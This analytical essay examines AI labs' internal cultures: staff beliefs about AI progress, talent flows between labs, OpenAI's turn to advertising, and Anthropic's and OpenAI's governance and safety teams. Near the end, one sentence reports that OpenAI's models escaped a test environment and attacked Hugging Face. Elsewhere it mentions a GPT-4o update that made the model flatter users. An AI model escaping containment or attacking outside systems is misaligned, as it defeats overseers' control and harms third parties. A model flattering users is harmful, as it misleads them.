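The rates are invented, but they show how modest preferences at each stage can produce a workforce very different from the field. They also show why selection and socialisation tend to occur together. Believers would be the majority in about 6 per cent of random five-person teams drawn from the field, and in about 92 per cent of those drawn from this lab. A sceptic who was in a comfortable majority at university would therefore usually be outnumbered at the lab, and would hear the case for rapid progress much more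 often than the case against it.

### How researchers explain the divide

Field and colleagues asked researchers about these differences in interviews conducted in August and September 2025 and published in March 2026. The interviews were mainly about whether AI could take over AI research and so speed up its own development. Of the 25 participants, seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were at universities, and the rest came from non-profits or other parts of industry.

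Twenty of the 25 considered this one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about how likely it was to happen soon. Most of those at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path from current systems to automated research. Academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Everyone at the companies reported regular discussions of the subject at work, and some said their leaders encouraged these discussions. But one doctoral student thought most AI researchers never considered the subject.

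Participants offered three explanations for the divide. A former lab researcher pointed to direct experience, saying that people inside the labs had watched several years of rapid progress and seen repeated predictions of a slowdown turn out to be wrong. Lab participants also mentioned self-selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the labs. More sceptical participants said that companies that depend on investors have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems will do.

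Direct experience and social pressure can both change employees' minds after they join a lab. Outsiders would have reason to take employees' forecasts seriously if they had changed their minds because they saw better evidence. But the near-unanimity inside a lab would be weak evidence about the future of AI if people had come to agree because disagreement was uncomfortable.

University researchers face incentives too. One academic said that a researcher who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, risked ridicule as "a bit of a crackpot". A lab researcher thought academics feared losing funding if they discussed such ideas. Part of the divide may therefore come from university researchers keeping quiet about beliefs they share with the labs. Some of them may also move to a lab because they can speak more freely there, which would be another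 form of selection.

A professor in China told the interviewers that Chinese AI companies mostly wanted to make money from applications and gave little thought to AI taking over the world. If so, working on advanced models is not enough on its own to create the belief. European participants, particularly from Germany and the United Kingdom, also described more scepticism than in Silicon Valley. People may therefore get the belief partly from where they live and whom they know, which could happen long before they join a lab. But this evidence is a few people's impression of whole countries, and Google DeepMind, one of the leading labs, began in London.

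The sample is also too small to say much about how common any view is, and most of the people invited did not take part. Ten of the 25 participants came through other participants' recommendations or through contacts from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. The four former lab employees had mixed views on how clear the path was. Doubters may tend to leave, or people may begin to doubt after leaving, but with four people it could easily be chance.

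### Anthropic's surveys

The surveys at Anthropic were far larger. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 US adults, and 1,334 Anthropic staff answered mostly the same questions, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. On average, the staff expected AI to be able to do 75 per cent of their own work by 2030, while US workers expected 28 per cent.

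The two groups nearly agreed about current AI, with about a quarter of each thinking it could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. The Italian site argued that if privileged access to AI explained the gap, the groups should also have disagreed about what AI can do now. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that staff know about abilities the public has not seen. It is weaker against the former lab researcher's explanation, because someone who has watched several generations of models improve may agree with an outsider about today's model and still expect the next one to be much better.

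Sacher and colleagues also found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and that the link was about equally strong. They concluded that the groups had different experience of AI's abilities but did not seem to hold different theories of the labour market, according to a summary on PyTorchKR, a Korean forum for AI developers. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26 per cent said that a suitable task took a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59 per cent of Anthropic staff. Wilmers and colleagues reported that, by August, the agents that employees directed were working about six hours for every hour an employee worked. Staff also have larger budgets for AI tools and can often try unreleased models, according to a summary of a Business Insider story on the Chinese news site IT Home.

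However, the surveys cannot show whether that experience changed anyone's mind. People who expect a lot from AI are more likely to apply to an AI company and to use AI heavily wherever they work. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56 per cent expected it to manage at least seven of eight listed tasks by 2030, compared with 28 per cent of those who had never used it. The regular users could just as easily have been enthusiastic before they started using AI as become so through using it.

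The general public is also the wrong group for measuring selection, because most US adults would never apply for a job at Anthropic. For selection alone to turn a population in which 39 per cent hold a belief into a workforce in which 91 per cent do, believers would have to be about 16 times as likely as everyone else to end up there. If 70 per cent of the realistic candidates already held the belief, believers would need to be only a little over four times as likely to join. Socialisation could also produce a workforce with 91 per cent believers from the same candidates, if Anthropic hired without regard to belief and then converted seven out of ten of the sceptics it hired.

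Comparing people in similar jobs narrows the gap. TecnoAndroid reported that US workers in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 33 per cent of their work by 2030, and regular AI users among them expected 40 per cent. Occupation and AI use together account for 12 points of the 47-point gap between US workers overall and Anthropic staff. Some of the remaining 35 points may reflect real differences between jobs, since an Anthropic engineer who already delegates most coding to agents has more work that AI could do. The question about a Nobel-level discovery avoids this problem because everyone was predicting the same event.

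Anthropic has grown so quickly that half its employees had been there for less than about nine months, according to an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). If that was also true of the people who answered in August, at least 82 per cent of the newer half must have expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, even if every longer-serving colleague did too. In that case, most newcomers either arrived with the belief or acquired it within months. However, Kedrosky's figure is an outsider's estimate from November, and the newest employees may have been less likely to answer.

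People can form high expectations of AI without working at a lab. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #191* that 58 per cent of Anthropic's staff expected Claude to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2027, and he thought the figure should have been over 95 per cent. A regular reader of his blog could arrive at Anthropic with higher expectations than many of its staff.

Incentives are harder to rule out. Anthropic ran the staff survey itself, three months before its shares went on sale. High expectations of AI help support an AI company's share price. Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to hope for rapid progress, which may influence what they believe as well as what they say.

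### An employee who was not persuaded

Ivan Vendrov's memoir *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, published in October 2026, describes his recruitment, persuasion and departure. According to NDTV, Vendrov had been a software engineer at Google for more than five years when a conversation with an Anthropic co-founder about making AI go well led him to join in 2022. He already cared about the company's stated purpose when he joined, so he is an example of selection.

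His doubts began within weeks. Anthropic seemed to him to be prioritising commercial uses, such as automated customer support, to pay for larger models and more research. He also doubted that its approach to safety would work for more powerful systems. He felt the company was not doing what mattered, but he found his colleagues' case very persuasive and wrote that "I can't win any of the arguments". He responded by looking for stronger evidence and working harder. After months of stress he resigned in April 2023, before he had earned any shares.

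The memoir also describes how a newcomer might learn the company's norms. One evening a sushi chef served the staff at the office. The next day a co-founder wrote on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, that the meal set the wrong tone and that he would have preferred rice and beans. Anyone who read the message learned, without a recruiter or formal policy, what kind of person the founders wanted an employee to be.

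Vendrov came to doubt whether Anthropic's work was a good response to powerful AI, which is a separate question from how soon such AI will arrive. A survey limited to future capabilities would miss this kind of disagreement and could count him as a typical employee until he left. His departure also slightly increased agreement among the remaining staff, although it changed nobody's opinion.

Vendrov warned readers not to generalise from his experience to the whole company. He was a junior employee and reconstructed much of the story from memory, including the gist of conversations rather than their exact words. He also described brilliant colleagues and leaders who could take criticism. Another early employee described a very different experience in the LessWrong discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*. This commenter wrote that they joined Anthropic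 in 2021 to help AI go well for humanity and still believed the company was an extraordinarily good way to do so.

Kevin Roose, a journalist who visited Anthropic around the time Vendrov left, thought the company was making money only grudgingly rather than putting business first. In his 2023 notes, which he read in NPR's *Machine Gods* (2026), he also called it "the most worried company I have covered". Anthropic then had about 150 people and an early version of Claude that few members of the public used. Its staff were already deeply worried before they had worked with anything like the models of 2026, which suggests that many had brought the worry with them. But most of the founders and some of the staff had worked on earlier models elsewhere, so that experience could also have contributed.

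### How to separate the explanations

Surveying the same people before, during and after their time at a lab would make it much easier to tell the explanations apart. Researchers would also need a comparison group, because opinions are changing outside the labs too. According to NDTV, Morning Consult found in September 2026 that the share of US adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39 to 44 per cent in a month.

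People who received an offer from a lab but took a job elsewhere would make a good comparison group, because the lab had wanted them too. Suppose that 70 per cent of each group held a given belief at the time of the offer, and that two years later 91 per cent of those who joined held it, compared with 80 per cent of those who did not. Ten points of the joiners' 21-point rise would then reflect changes that also happened outside the lab, and the lab could account for at most the other 11. Its effect might be smaller, because the people who turned down the offer may already have been less open to persuasion.

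The study would need only about 200 people in each group to have roughly a four in five chance of detecting a difference between 80 and 90 per cent. Anthropic obtained more than three times that many answers in four days. Timing would matter more than size, because job applicants have a strong reason to sound enthusiastic about the company's mission. An independent team would need to ask the questions after candidates had received an offer, and keep the answers from the employer.

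To distinguish learning from conformity, the researchers could ask for forecasts checkable within a year, such as which tests the next models would pass. If employees' forecasts became more accurate than the comparison group's, the employees probably learned something from working at the lab. If the forecasts became more confident and more alike but no more accurate, social pressure would be the likelier cause. The researchers could also survey people after they leave, since beliefs held mainly to fit in should weaken once people have new colleagues. They would need to count separately anyone who left because they had stopped believing, which would require surveying employees shortly before they resigned.

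## Do new hires bring their former employers' habits with them?

An engineer who joins an AI lab after ten years at another company has learned how that company tested products, which numbers its managers watched and what they counted as success. If new hires bring such habits with them, a lab's priorities could change because of where it recruits, without any founder or investor choosing the change. Research on law firms suggests that founders copy the firms they came from. Recruits may find this harder because, unlike founders, they join a company that already has rules, and its managers may want to keep them.

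### The routes between labs

Google Brain, the deep-learning group that Google merged with DeepMind in 2023, trained many of the people who later built its rivals. Ilya Sutskever left it to co-found OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah went from Google Brain to OpenAI, then left to found Anthropic. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz also went from Google Brain to OpenAI, then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) includes Thinking Machines, xAI and the French company Mistral in its map of such routes.

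People sometimes carry an interest from one employer to the next, even if it was unusual at the first. Amodei and Olah were at Google when they worked on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and both kept working on safety at OpenAI and Anthropic. This was hardly a Google habit, since most of Google Brain worked on other things.

Some founders of new labs have gone back to old ones. In January 2026 Zoph, Metz and a colleague, Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). Another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had already returned to Meta (Contrary Research, *Thinking Machines Lab*). Kahn and Goldman suggested three likely reasons: higher pay, more computing power and a clearer product. A former OpenAI researcher told them that the departures "have more to do with money than otherwise". Zoph left OpenAI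 again after five months (Forlini, 2026, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*), which gave him little time to change the company's habits or pick them up.

### A map of AI careers

The largest study of these movements appeared in October 2026. Li and colleagues used about 535 million employment records from 58 countries to trace moves between listed companies from 2010 to 2022. They counted a job as AI work if its title or description contained any of 213 terms. They scored each company with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A company scores highly if it attracts people from other high-scoring companies.

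AI recruits became more concentrated. The tenth of companies that hired the most took 55.8 per cent of them in 2010 and 73.0 per cent in 2022. Past success in hiring also helped a company to hire more. The researchers estimated the relationship as

$$\text{new hires} \propto k^{\alpha}$$

where *k* is the number of people a company has already hired. In the United States α was 1.046 for AI workers, so a company with ten times as many past hires would attract about 11 times as many new ones. For other workers α was 0.965, which gives about nine times as many.

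A few companies take most of the recruits, but which companies lead changes often. In an average year, about 27 per cent of the American companies in the top tenth by PageRank dropped out of it, compared with just under 10 per cent in the network of other workers.

A company whose score rose by one standard deviation was worth about 2.3 per cent more the following year, after adjustment for its assets and workforce size. Without these adjustments, the figure was about 6 per cent, so size and resources accounted for most of the apparent link. Companies whose rank jumped suddenly were later worth about 10 per cent more than similar companies, but their earnings did not clearly rise. Recruits may bring valuable knowledge that takes years to raise earnings, or investors may like companies that sought-after people want to join. The study did not directly measure whether knowledge moved between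 companies.

### Which labs keep their people

More recent figures on the labs come from two companies with a commercial interest in such data. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, uses its own career database to help the start-ups it invests in, and Zeki Data sells information about technical talent. Nolan (2025) reported SignalFire's figures in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, and Nolan (2026) reported Zeki's in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

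| Lab | Share of recent hires who stayed (SignalFire, 2025) | Arrivals per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

SignalFire looked at employees hired over the previous two years. Zeki relied on public information and tracked only research and advanced engineering staff, 20,900 of them at ten companies.

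DeepMind was close to the top on SignalFire's measure but is at the bottom on Zeki's, where its ratio has fallen from about 12 in the spring of 2023. But the ratio depends heavily on how fast a lab is growing. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 staff and lose 100 of them in a year. If one hires 2,200 people and the other hires 200, their ratios are 22 and 2, although their staff are equally likely to leave. Zeki estimated that Anthropic's technical workforce had grown by about 152 per cent a year and DeepMind's by 27 per cent, so Anthropic's ratio of 22 is partly due to rapid hiring.

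SignalFire found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. According to Zeki, 25 per cent of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI.

If new hires easily brought their former employers' habits with them, Anthropic should be becoming more like Google. SignalFire (2026) found that six AI labs, taken together, had come to resemble large technology companies in their mix of staff, particularly in sales, marketing and design. Recruiters and other human resources staff made up 9.2 per cent of the labs' workforce, a higher share than at the large companies. But SignalFire attributed the resemblance to the labs' commercial needs, which seems right, because a company that sells software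 to thousands of businesses needs a sales department wherever its engineers used to work.

DeepMind's recent history suggests that researchers don't always keep the habits they bring with them. Many of its researchers came for open-ended science and expected to publish. After ChatGPT, managers moved people to Gemini and delayed some papers by six months to keep them from competitors. One former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research lab "suddenly" had to build products for Google. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had 29 authors, and 13 of them had left by August 2026. Researchers with academic habits were there first and in large numbers, but those habits didn't stop the change.

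### Meta's former staff at OpenAI

The best-known claim about imported habits is that former Meta employees turned OpenAI towards user growth and advertising, which made Facebook rich. In October 2025 The Information found about 630 former Meta employees who listed OpenAI as their current employer on LinkedIn. They made up about 20 per cent of OpenAI's roughly 3,000 staff and had their own Slack channel.

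The figure is hard to interpret without a matching count of former Google staff. Meta has about 75,000 employees, and few other companies have built products for billions of people, so any fast-growing consumer company would probably hire many people from Meta. A fifth of the workforce is also too small a share to decide a company's priorities by numbers alone.

Any large influence more likely came from people in senior posts. Fidji Simo, who had run the Facebook app, took charge of OpenAI's consumer products in August 2025 as chief executive of applications. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2025), which quotes The Information's report at length, other Meta alumni ran OpenAI's marketing, recruiting and consumer-product engineering.

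The report also describes a 2024 memo by Kevin Weil, a former Meta executive who had recently become OpenAI's chief product officer. He wanted ChatGPT to reach a billion weekly users. A former employee said that Murati and some other executives disliked the emphasis on numbers and thought OpenAI should attract users by building a good product. Early in 2025, an employee task force circulated a survey asking whether OpenAI's culture was becoming too much like Meta's, and later widened the question to large technology companies in general. The survey is good evidence that some staff were worried, but they could have been wrong about the cause.

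Growth targets may have affected the models themselves. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads*, which summarises the same report, user engagement metrics had begun to take precedence in the final stage of training. ChatGPT often ended its answers by suggesting what to ask next, a common way to keep people using a product.

Calvin French-Owen's memoir, *Reflections on OpenAI*, has the clearest example of something that moved from Meta to OpenAI. He described "a very significant Meta → OpenAI pipeline" among engineers, and wrote that OpenAI had built its own version of TAO, the system Meta uses to store and look up connections between people, posts and other items. Many companies want more users, but TAO is a particular design with a known origin, so its appearance at OpenAI is hard to explain without Meta's influence. However, TAO is infrastructure,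 and engineers could copy it without having any opinion about advertising.

French-Owen also thought OpenAI resembled early Meta because it had a hugely popular consumer app, immature infrastructure and a wish to move fast. OpenAI might have had all three without hiring anybody from Meta.

### Which came first

In 2024 Sam Altman called combining ads with AI "uniquely unsettling". That December his chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the Financial Times that OpenAI was considering ads, according to Axios' *OpenAI looks at chatbot ads* (2024). She soon added that it had "no active plans to pursue advertising", as quoted in TheWrap's *OpenAI Considers Ads, Wants to Be ‘Thoughtful’ About Serving Them*.

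OpenAI announced Simo's appointment in May 2025, as Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role*. The company was already considering ads five months earlier. The staff survey also came before her appointment, as did the GPT-4o update that flattered users after OpenAI gave their ratings more influence in training.

These dates do not entirely rule out influence from Meta's alumni. Weil had helped build Instagram's advertising business, and he was at OpenAI before Friar spoke. Simo had also joined OpenAI's board in 2024, according to Mint's *Who is Fidji Simo?* Either could have argued for advertising in private. But according to Business Today's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI explores advertising model amid revenue expansion efforts* (2024), OpenAI had by then hired specialists from Google as well as Meta, including Shivakumar Venkataraman, Google's former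 head of search advertising. Friar had run Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network that also depends on ads.

By October 2025 Altman was saying that he found ads "somewhat distasteful" but liked the ones on Instagram. OpenAI then delayed its ads when it declared a "code red" on 2 December and moved resources to improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. OpenAI put competing with other models ahead of advertising even though Simo, a former head of Facebook, was running the product.

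OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test ads in the United States, and a researcher, Zoë Hitzig, resigned over them the following month. It didn't hire Dave Dugan, who had spent more than a decade selling advertising at Meta, to run the business until March, so his arrival can't explain the decision to sell ads. His hiring does show how one recruit can lead to another. Dugan had worked closely with Simo at Meta, and an old acquaintance of his credited her with hiring him, according to Digiday's *Who is OpenAI’s global head of ads, David Dugan?*. *OpenAI appoints ad sales duo for ANZ push* (McCleery, 2026) reports that two more sales staff, one from Meta and one from Google, joined Dugan's team in Australia and New Zealand in July.

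### Hiring for a choice already made

OpenAI may instead have hired growth specialists because it had already decided to pursue growth. Companies pick senior recruits for their past work, so when a company changes direction after they arrive, it may have hired them to make that change. Bertrand and Schoar faced the same problem when studying managers who moved between firms.

OpenAI had strong reasons to want growth by then. ChatGPT had 200 million weekly users in August 2024, and the company expected its revenue to rise from $3.7 billion that year to $11.7 billion the next, according to TheWrap. Most of those users paid nothing, but every answer cost OpenAI money. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, links Altman's change of mind to internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026.

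Other AI companies were exploring ads in late 2024, according to Axios. Anthropic, which earns most of its money from businesses, promised in February 2026 to keep ads out of Claude. This suggests that having many non-paying users affects a company's decision to run ads more than where its managers used to work, although a fair comparison would also require counting the Meta alumni at Anthropic.

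OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) presented the ads and a wider launch of its $8-a-month subscription as part of making AI available to more people. Simo promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. In response to The Information's report, a spokesperson said the company hires for "diverse perspectives". The access argument is compatible with the financial one, because ads can both pay for free use and reduce losses.

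Simo also presented her years at Meta as a warning. At her first all-staff meeting, she said she did not want to repeat her time there. She later told Wired that Meta had not been good at anticipating the risks its products would create in society (Paoli, 2025, *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo says Meta’s team didn’t anticipate risks of AI products*). One of her first projects at OpenAI was on users' mental health, and she oversaw the introduction of parental controls. She had good reason to reassure nervous colleagues and the public, so the controls are better evidence than her remarks. But people do sometimes learn from an employer what to avoid, and a count of 630 Meta alumni doesn't distinguish those who want to copy Meta from those who left in disgust.

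Several of the executives have since left. Weil announced his departure in April 2026, according to Forlini. Simo went on medical leave the same month and gave up her full-time post in July. The marketing chief, Kate Rouch, also stepped down for health reasons. Simo's duties passed to three executives who had not come from Meta. They were Greg Brockman, Friar and the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI's CEO Of Applications Fidji Simo To Step Down Amid Health Struggles*.

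The advertising business kept growing without them. In October OpenAI announced a new ad format with images and said that ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion people a week, more than Weil's target, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The policy therefore probably didn't depend on a few executives. But Dugan still ran the ads, Simo still advised on them part-time, and the company was hiring more people from Meta, according to The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices*. The business would also have kept growing if the departed executives' habits had already spread within the company.

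OpenAI would probably have turned to advertising even without its recruits from Meta, because it had losses to finance and a vast audience that mostly didn't pay. The recruits may have sped up the change and influenced the form it took.

### What a career record can show

A career record is most useful for ruling out explanations. Its dates show that Dugan arrived too late to have caused the decision to sell ads, and that Simo took her executive job after OpenAI began considering them. The record does not show what Weil argued for in meetings or whether anyone listened.

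Researchers with access to OpenAI's internal documents could check which metrics each product team reported before and after it got a manager from Meta, and compare those teams with others whose new managers came from Google. If only the teams with managers from Meta began to set targets for daily use, Meta's habits would be a likely cause, unless OpenAI had chosen those managers for teams that were about to change anyway.

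Even then, an idea may spread between companies without following anyone's career. Weil wrote in his memo that he wanted ChatGPT to pass the "toothbrush test", meaning that people would use it every day, like a toothbrush. The phrase came from Larry Page, co-founder of Google, though staff who worried about Meta's influence might easily have taken it for a Facebook idea.

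## Does a founding culture survive rapid growth and outside money?

Anthropic had about 40 staff when it first raised money in 2021. By September 2026 it had about 5,300, according to Mowshowitz. OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donations and now has investors who expect a return. Most people at both companies joined long after the founders had decided what each company was for.

A founding culture might survive in a company's words, its people, its budget or the losses it is willing to accept. Words are the easiest of these to check, but also the easiest to keep up. Accepting a large loss is much harder to fake, though outsiders seldom learn what a company has turned down. OpenAI's founders promised research free from pressure to make money, while Anthropic's promised to put safety first. Breaking such promises may also hurt a company commercially, since the Stanford start-ups that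 changed their founders' blueprint failed more often.

### OpenAI's purpose and legal form

OpenAI has changed its legal structure twice. In 2019 the non-profit set up a company under its control that could take investors' money but capped their returns. If one of the first investors put in $10 million and the stake grew to $3 billion, the investor could keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get the rest.

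In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it decided to leave the non-profit in control, and it completed the rest of the change that October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. The change removed the caps on investors' returns, so the investor in the example would now keep all $3 billion.

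OpenAI argued that it needed an ordinary share structure to raise enough money, and that a stake then worth about $130 billion made the Foundation one of the richest charities in the world. But the founders had designed the caps for the case where AI produced enormous profits, which is when they would have mattered most. The Foundation would then have received everything above a fixed limit. Instead, it received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant would increase the Foundation's share of an extreme success, but the Foundation would still receive only part of the gains.

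OpenAI's non-profit also changed the official wording of its mission. In its tax filing for 2023, it said it wanted to build AI that "safely benefits humanity" without needing to make a financial return. In its filing for 2024, it left out both safety and the financial clause. The change is less significant than it seems, because OpenAI's charter had used a similar short version since 2018.

### Anthropic's purpose and voting rules

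Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start. According to the Los Angeles Times commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the phrase "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in Anthropic's 318-page preliminary prospectus. The count means little, because lawyers repeat a defined term wherever they need it.

In the filing, Anthropic describes a culture where AI capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. But on the first day of trading, Dario Amodei called the push and pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions" at the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). His description is more useful for judging priorities because he admits a conflict.

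The founders have backed up the words with voting rules. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven jointly hold 50.1 per cent of the votes and have an equal say in how to use them, so any four can decide. A founder can sell or give away 98 per cent of the shares they held at the flotation and keep that say, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

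That rule would allow the founders to give away most of their wealth without losing control. All seven have pledged to donate 80 per cent, but the pledges are not binding, and the founders were still working out how to do it when Amodei was interviewed for Búsqueda's *Dario Amodei, líder de Anthropic*. His 245 million shares were worth about $18 billion at the $74 price assumed in the prospectus, so he would keep about $3.6 billion after giving away 80 per cent. Keeping the pledge would therefore cut his personal gain from a rising share price to a fifth, which is still a large sum.

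Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, is meant to keep the company from pursuing only profit. In 2023 Vox described the founders as ceding control of the board to experts who would help keep them ethical. The Trust has kept its power to elect directors, but according to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can together overrule it. Employees get these votes mostly by pledging shares to charity. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is a global health leader, and the board has a separate committee on safety and risk, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

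These arrangements protect the founders' priorities from investors, but give much less protection if the founders change their minds. OpenAI's original structure had the opposite weakness. Its non-profit board could dismiss Sam Altman and did so in November 2023, but he was back within days.

### Who stays, and who can object

OpenAI has repeatedly set up teams to look after its founding concerns and then closed them.

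| Team | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Finding ways to control AI more capable than people | Began in July 2023; OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for very powerful AI | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024, when its head, Miles Brundage, left |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining and promoting the company's mission | Began in September 2024; OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 |

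Jan Leike, who led Superalignment with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the leadership about core priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sutskever left the same week but said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. The two people best placed to judge gave opposite public assessments, although Sutskever may have been more guarded after his part in removing Altman.

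When a company closes a team, its members may continue their work elsewhere in the company. OpenAI defended a larger reorganisation on these grounds in July 2026, when its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving and the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, noted that this was the second such move in less than two years. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the reorganisation would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

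The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users supports Chen's case. Expert testers noticed the problem only when the model was nearly ready to launch. A safety researcher on the training team could have questioned the use of thumbs-up ratings months earlier. The argument against the reorganisation is that the same executive is now responsible for both progress and caution. A researcher who wants to delay a model has to persuade a manager whose own success depends partly on finishing it.

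A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, weeks after the company's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI denied the report. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), it was undisputed that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI said they all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin's original article argued that no single team now had the whole picture. Both descriptions can be accurate, since one manager can oversee several specialists without having a team that studies how the risks combine.

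At Anthropic, the continuity is mostly in the leadership. All seven founders remain, and the first 17 employees were all still there at the time of Búsqueda's interview. Seventeen people would have been more than 40 per cent of the company in 2021, but only about 0.3 per cent now. Several senior managers came from consumer technology companies, including the chief product officer, Mike Krieger, who co-founded Instagram, according to Observer.

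Anthropic tries to choose newcomers who share its outlook. Daniela Amodei has said that it has held culture interviews since the beginning. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in August that Dario Amodei was worried about people joining for the wrong reasons, and that candidates faced a blunt question about money. One candidate remembered a scenario in which a safety decision made the share price collapse. According to Mint's *Mission vs profit at Anthropic*, another admitted that they would not be happy to see the shares fall to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Two former employees disputed that the company asked this question.

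Even if it does, the question probably works less well than it used to. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching, and anyone who wants the job for the money now knows what to say. The interview was a better test in 2021, when the shares were worth little and few people outside the AI safety movement had heard of the company.

Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic said it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, left in February 2026 and wrote that the organisation "constantly" faced "pressures to set aside what matters most" (quoted in The Decoder, *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*). But he said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society, so he was not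 only accusing his employer.

Some people who cared about safety at OpenAI now work at Anthropic. Leike leads its alignment science, and Andrea Vallone, who worked on how OpenAI's models should behave, joined in January 2026. On this measure, their moves weaken OpenAI's founding culture and strengthen Anthropic's, although the industry still has the same number of people working on safety.

### Where the money and computing power go

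OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. This was one of the few budget promises that outsiders could check. Because the amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, the share would fall to less than 7 per cent after one year and just over 2 per cent after two. Even so, Leike said when he left that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

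In early 2026, ten current and former OpenAI employees told the Financial Times about a wider shift towards ChatGPT (republished in The Irish Times as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*). Researchers had to apply to senior executives for computing "credits", and those working on anything other than large language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected.

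Chen rejected this account, saying that long-term, foundational research still took up most of OpenAI's computing power and investment, with hundreds of projects started by researchers rather than managers. Both sides could be right. Suppose research gets 60 per cent of a company's computing power, and the share of that research devoted to language models rises from 70 to 95 per cent. Research still gets most of the computing power, but research on everything else falls from 18 to 3 per cent of the total.

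Not every refusal was necessarily commercial. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research, wanted more resources for models that keep learning after training. He left in January after a stand-off with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who reportedly disagreed with his approach and thought language models were more promising. They might have had the same argument at a non-profit with limited computing power. But former employees also said competition made it hard for OpenAI to slow down or try something different, and its founders had hoped to avoid that pressure.

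Anthropic had raised $141 billion by June 2026 and still held about $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz. But it has promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on computing, and about half of that is due by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, while its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about $67 billion a year. It owes much of the money whether or not it uses the computers. The founders' votes protect them from impatient shareholders but not from these contracts, which would make a long pause extremely expensive.

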